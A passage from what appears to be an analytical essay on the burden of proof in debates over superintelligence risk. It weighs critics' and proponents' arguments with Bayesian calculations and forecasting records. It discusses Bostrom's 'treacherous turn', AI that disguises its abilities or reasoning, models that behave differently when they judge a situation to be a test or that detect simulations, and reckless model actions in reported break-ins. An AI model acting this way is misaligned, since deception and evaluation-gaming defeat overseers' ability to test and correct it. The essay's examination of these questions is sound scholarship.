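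Still, nobody has time to refute every scenario, so Dubhashi can reasonably ask which ones deserve a reply. Plausibly, a scenario deserves one if it comes with a mechanism and well-informed people take it seriously after examining it. The superintelligence argument meets both conditions. In Grace's 2023 survey, more than a third of the AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, however the question was worded. A critic can then say "I have more urgent things to do", which is a claim about priorities and doesn't imply that the danger is negligible.

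### What Alexander and Russell ask of critics

In a May 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander makes a more specific demand of anyone who says that AI will never reach some frightening level. If they have a model of AI progress, he asks what it assumes about data centers and algorithms, and where they think earlier models went wrong. If they regard AI progress as a mystery, he asks why they don't use Lindy's Law, the default that gives the trend a 22% chance of ending within two years.

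The demand is fair, but proponents also have something to justify. Lindy's Law concerns how long a trend lasts, not how capable the resulting systems will be. Seven more years of progress might produce a system that beats people at everything important, or one that proves theorems brilliantly but still can't choose a research project. A proponent who relies on the default has to explain why that many years of progress would produce the first kind of system.

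Critics can also compare today's AI with earlier approaches, an option Alexander leaves out. The expert systems of the 1980s, which followed rules that programmers wrote after interviewing specialists, improved for some years and then disappointed the companies that had bought them. Critics can reason from cases like this without a model of data centers. But they have to show that today's systems belong in the same group, which is hard because these systems have already done many things that the older ones never could.

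Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made a stronger demand in 2019 in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He complained that skeptics had failed to explain why superintelligent AI would "necessarily remain under human control" and hadn't even tried to explain why nobody would ever develop it. He cited a report in which a group of AI researchers said, without giving any argument, that superhuman robots probably weren't possible. Other skeptics had told him that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world.

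But "necessarily" is too strong a standard. To reject the motive or success claim, a critic only has to show that catastrophe is improbable. Requiring critics to guarantee human control is as unfair as requiring proponents to produce a finished superintelligence.

The choice of starting point can also shift the burden of proof. Vredenburgh thinks Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's list of ways to survive has the advantage of putting this burden on people who are confident that humanity will survive. They then have to say what they expect institutions to do, as well as what they expect of AI. Shifting the burden helps reveal hidden assumptions, but it can't change the odds, because a 90% chance of survival is the same estimate as a 10% chance of disaster.

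### Whether people can worry about a machine nobody knows how to build

Hattiangadi thinks critics have very little to justify, because there is no rational basis yet for concern. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, quotes her argument from a video by the Institute for Future Studies in Stockholm, where they both work. She argues that the doom scenario requires AI to become smarter than people, and that predicting this is likely by 2030 relies on machines that can build machines smarter than us. But nobody can say exactly what operations those machines would carry out, she argues, because anyone who knew would have built them already. She therefore calls the prediction "purely speculative".

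Häggström objects that nothing in the argument is specific to AI. Nobody knows exactly how to build any technology that doesn't exist yet, so by this reasoning no future technology could justify concern. Economists would also have no basis for forecasting growth, since it comes mainly from new technology.

His main example is nuclear energy. On September 11, 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine". The next day, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In August 1939, Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about a weapon that nobody had built. If Hattiangadi's argument were sound, their warning would have had no rational basis.

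The example refutes her general principle, but Häggström chose a case in which the skeptic turned out to be wrong. Many predicted technologies never arrived, and the example can't show whether superintelligence will be one of them. The history better shows when concern becomes reasonable. In 1933 Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction but didn't know of any element that would sustain one. By the summer of 1939 physicists had split uranium and found that it released neutrons, which could split more uranium. They still couldn't build a bomb, but they had a mechanism and could measure parts of it.

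Superintelligence is somewhere between those two dates. It could come about through AI that improves AI. Companies are already measuring how much AI research AI does, but nobody has shown that this cycle of improvement can sustain itself.

Häggström also notes that Hattiangadi's conclusion is ambiguous. It could mean that the probability of superhuman AI by 2030 is insignificant, or that people should ignore the possibility however probable it is. Not knowing how to build superhuman AI is a good reason to distrust anyone who is sure it will arrive by 2030, but it doesn't justify being sure that it won't. Ignoring any danger regardless of its probability would also be hard to defend.

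### How much evidence an extraordinary claim needs

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad puts the burden of proof on proponents. He calls a claim extraordinary if it is improbable before anyone looks at the evidence for it, and says such a claim needs correspondingly strong evidence. He thinks advocates of an intelligence explosion need much more than a demonstration that it is possible or a few suggestive considerations, though he doesn't say it is physically impossible.

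One of his examples is a prediction whose date has just arrived. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to the growth of the world's population, which had been speeding up, and calculated that the population would become infinite in 2026. The population is now about eight billion, and its growth has been slowing for decades.

Bayes' rule gives Thorstad's principle an exact form:

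odds after the evidence = odds before × (P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false))

Suppose someone initially gives a claim a probability of 0.1%, or odds of 1 to 999. The table shows how strong the evidence has to be to raise that probability to different levels.

| Probability after the evidence | How many times likelier the evidence must be if the claim is true |
|---:|---:|
| 1% | 10 |
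| 10% | 111 |
| 50% | 999 |
| 95% | 18,981 |

A proponent who is 95% sure of catastrophe therefore needs evidence about 170 times as strong as a proponent who puts the risk at 10% does. Thorstad's demand is a serious problem for Yudkowsky and Soares, but a much smaller one for someone who says only that a superintelligence might harm us.

The result depends heavily on the starting probability. Someone who starts at 5% can reach 10% with evidence that is only about twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Thorstad has good reason to start low, because he is discussing intelligence that keeps growing faster until machines exceed people by about as much as people exceed mice. The trajectory claim doesn't require that. What counts as ordinary is also debatable. Over thousands of years the world economy has grown at an increasing rate, so further acceleration might continue an old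 pattern. However, the fastest sustained growth anyone has seen was exponential, meaning its rate stayed constant.

### Whether any observation could count against the argument

Another complaint is that no evidence could refute the proponents' theory. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) say that Yudkowsky and Soares offer vague theory and analogies where they should offer data. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company, and say its critics tell them that their work will destroy the world. They point out that the main chapter on misaligned goals in Yudkowsky and Soares's book has a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary AI called Mink, but almost no research on real systems.

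Barnett and colleagues say it would be unreasonable to demand evidence from an actual superintelligence, but they want a theory that also makes predictions about earlier systems, so that people can find out whether it is wrong. In their view, Yudkowsky and Soares explain away whatever happens. When AI systems behave badly, Yudkowsky and Soares count this as evidence of "alien drives" in their book's online supplement, though people also blackmail, cheat and flatter. When AI systems behave well, they call this weak evidence, because companies train the systems to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies is planning to poison the office. That is possible, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

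Readers of the essay replied that an argument can be sound without experiments, and that some dangerous behavior may not appear until systems are very capable. One reader added that when researchers do produce such behavior in weaker systems, people dismiss the result as artificial. A stronger reply, from another reader, was that goals don't need to be alien to be dangerous. A selfish person who became superintelligent would also be a threat, so showing that AI has human drives would be little comfort.

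The charge that the argument is untestable is partly right, because passing a test may be only weak evidence that a system's goals are good, though failing it can be strong evidence that they are harmful. Suppose a proponent gives a 30% chance that a system has harmful goals. The system would pass a certain test 80% of the time if its goals were harmful, because it might be pretending, and 99% of the time if they were good. A pass would lower the proponent's estimate to about 26%, and a failure would raise it to about 90%.

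A proponent can consistently treat good behavior as weak evidence of safety and bad behavior as strong evidence of danger. But if they would become more worried when a system failed a test, they must become at least slightly less worried each time one passes, and these small reductions can add up to a large one over many different tests.

The break-ins at real companies, which Anthropic disclosed eight months after the essay appeared, partly tested the theory. If training shapes behavior mainly in the situations it covers, models should sometimes act recklessly in unfamiliar ones, and they did. But, as Barnett and colleagues would expect, Anthropic found no sign that the models were hiding their actions or pursuing their own goals.

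Barnett and colleagues also have to defend their forecast that AI will pass through many intermediate levels of power, during which developers will notice and correct problems, as engineers did with cars and planes. Their evidence is that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. This supports their forecast, but those models couldn't have prevented anyone from correcting them. By their own standard, Barnett and colleagues should also say what evidence in the next few years would convince them that correction was failing.

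### When an AI only seems safe

The hardest system to test would be one that behaved well because people were watching. Bostrom uses the term "treacherous turn" for the possibility that an unfriendly AI would cooperate until it was too strong for human opposition to matter. In the 2015 paper *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, the legal scholar Danaher compares this idea to a defense of belief in God. He says he wants to strengthen the case for taking AI risk seriously, not to ridicule it.

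The defense is a reply to an argument against God's existence. Suppose a deer dies slowly in a forest fire and nobody ever knows. The suffering seems pointless, the argument goes, so it probably is pointless, and a good and all-powerful God wouldn't have allowed it. Skeptical theists reply that this reasoning is unreliable, because God could have reasons that human minds can't grasp. Bostrom similarly denies that people can infer "this AI is safe" from "this AI seems safe", because a superintelligence could plan much further ahead than its testers.

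Danaher thinks both replies may prove too much. If any suffering might serve a hidden purpose, a believer who finds a badly injured child can't know whether helping is right. And if an AI could hide its abilities as well as its goals, a dangerous one might exist already. Danaher's examples were Google's self-driving car and Watson, the IBM system that won a television quiz. One could conclude that the idea is absurd and needs revising, or that it is correct and people should shut down AI research immediately. Danaher doesn't choose between these conclusions, but asks how plausible a possibility has to be before people take it into account.

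A reasonable standard would be that anyone who raises such a possibility has to say what abilities it requires and point to some sign that the system has them. The claim fails this standard for Watson, because nothing suggested that Watson could plan a deception. Today's models are a harder case. In Anthropic's 2025 experiment, Claude Opus 4 behaved very differently depending on whether it reasoned that the situation was real or a test, so good results in a test already need careful interpretation. But there is hardly any sign that current models have long-term plans to take power. The standard also applies to critics. If a critic says that something will probably stop progress, that remains a bare possibility until the critic says what would stop it.

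Danaher's comparison is also incomplete, because researchers can examine an AI in ways that don't depend on its behavior. They can study its internal processes, or secretly train a bad goal into a model and ask colleagues to find it. Bostrom anticipated this and suggested that a smart enough AI might disguise its thinking as well. A proponent who makes this argument has ruled out every test of the system itself, and so needs other grounds for suspicion, such as knowledge of how training works.

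### What past forecasts show

Each side accuses the other of bad predictions and bad motives. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, says that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong, and that working in the industry makes them less reliable. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, suspects AI researchers of the opposite bias, a reluctance to admit the dangers of a technology their income and reputation depend on. A job in AI could bias someone's forecasts either way, so the forecasts themselves are better evidence than the forecaster's job.

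The failure of two early predictions of human-level AI supports Ball. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do, and Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the century.

More recent forecasts have erred in the other direction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the first results of a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters predicted events related to threats to humanity. Four questions were about how well AI would do on difficult tests. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the results that AI later achieved.

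| Result | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---:|---:|
| Score on a mathematics benchmark (MATH) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on a general knowledge benchmark (MMLU) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on a reading benchmark (QuALITY) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Anyone who underestimated language models would probably have made all four of these mistakes, so they aren't independent. Forecasters also sometimes overestimate technology. The same superforecasters expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

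On the 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. This gives Alexander's default some support over short periods, although the rule did well partly because many of the quantities changed slowly. The institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy and their views on existential risk, so neither side can yet claim that the better forecasters agree with it.

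Pinker's view of AI progress is more mixed than his opponents suggest. Alexander says that at each stage Pinker found it implausible that AI would become more intelligent than it already was. In early 2023 Pinker pointed out that AI still couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and in the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and said, "I doubt it will improve exponentially." But the article that quotes him, the Harvard Gazette's *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?* (2023), also reports that he found ChatGPT truly impressive and thought it would be even more so once it made fewer errors. He expected some improvement, and he doubted that it would be exponential but didn't rule it out.

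Pinker's mistake was to treat AI's current failures as a guide to its future ones. Aaronson (2022) recalls in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* that Pinker and several others were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. GPT-4 no longer made some of those blunders. A critic who cites something AI can't do today therefore has to explain why the next system won't be able to do it either. But Pinker's mistake about the pace of progress is only weak evidence that he is wrong about what a superintelligence would want.

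Among the proponents, Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, has the best-known record. In 2021 he wrote a scenario of how AI would develop up to 2026, and Williams says it has held up surprisingly well. People remember that scenario because it did well, so it may make proponents as a group seem more accurate than they are. It is too early to score *AI 2027*, because in its scenario AI takes over most AI research only during 2027. Even if that happens on time, it will confirm only a forecast about ability, and the catastrophe later in the scenario also depends on the motive and success claims.

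### Questions for both sides

The same five questions can turn a slogan from either side into a position that other people can examine.

| | For a critic | For a proponent |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Which of the four claims do you deny? | Do you defend all four, and which catastrophe do you expect? |
| Meaning | Is it against physics, beyond current methods, or just not coming by a certain date? | Do you mean "might" or "will", and by when? |
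| Confidence | How sure are you, if the earlier claims are true? | How sure are you of each claim, if the earlier ones are true? |
| Grounds | What model or comparison gives you that number? | What supports that number besides a story or an analogy? |
| Test | What could you see in the next few years that would change your mind? | What good news would lower your estimate, and by how much? |

The first question rules out many objections. Yampolskiy sorts dozens of objections into six groups, and some, such as "AI can't be conscious" and "let the smarter beings win", don't deny any of the four claims. The view under the headline of Pinker's September letter, that "doomerism may be counterproductive", doesn't deny any of them either, because it is about the effects of warning people.

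Some critics object to the argument as a whole. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes Pinker as saying that people who worry about AI build long chains of reasoning, "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". Michael Shermer has said that the failure of any single step would prevent the apocalypse. That is true, but the number of steps doesn't show that any of them is likely to fail, so critics have to say which one is weak.

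Suppose a critic calls superintelligence a fantasy. She accepts that it could be built someday, because brains exist, but she is 95% sure that current methods won't produce it by 2040. Her reason is that companies train AI mainly on problems whose answers a computer can check, and nobody can check good judgment that way. If an AI chose research projects better than senior scientists for a whole year, she would lower her confidence to 50%.

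Maria began with a slogan, but she now gives a reason for denying the trajectory claim and specifies the date her denial extends to. Tom can still argue that 95% is too high, because her reason explains why AI lacks judgment today but doesn't show that nobody will find another way to train it in the next 14 years.

Then Maria questions Tom, who believes that a superintelligence will kill everyone. She asks whether he would admit to being wrong if people survived but machines ruled them forever. He says that would also be a catastrophe, so "kill everyone" was too specific. He puts the chance that the AI would have harmful goals at 60%, and the chance that it would win if it had them at 70%. "That's 42%," she says, "so why did you say 'will'?" When he cites the break-ins as evidence for the 60%, she points out that Anthropic's newer models behaved much better in a simulated version of the exercise.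 Tom objects that those models had detected the simulation. Maria asks what evidence would count. He says he would halve his 60% if researchers could find nearly every goal that colleagues had secretly planted in the strongest models, and found no similar goals in ordinary ones.

That would lower his total to 21%, which is still a serious risk. He has also agreed in advance to accept a result he might not like.

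Williams's November essay defends a moderate, carefully considered position that he calls responsible AI skepticism. He doubts that AI will soon automate its own research, quickly become superintelligent and then transform the world within a few years. He does not deny that superintelligence is possible or that AI is improving rapidly, and he declines to predict that current methods will soon stop producing progress. His first reason for doubting this scenario resembles Thorstad's: such things rarely happen, so the evidence for them has to be strong.

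He also says that none of the skeptical arguments he knows of is decisive, so skeptics have to accept that their opponents might be right, and this should weigh heavily in collective decisions. He thinks the arguments show at most that their opponents are wrong about speed and scale, not about the direction AI is heading.

This divides the burden of proof fairly, because Williams claims only as much as his reasons can support. But a skeptic's "might be right" is as vague as a proponent's "might harm us". Two readers could agree with every sentence of his essay while one put the chance of superintelligence by 2035 at 3% and the other at 30%. They would probably disagree about how much governments should do now.
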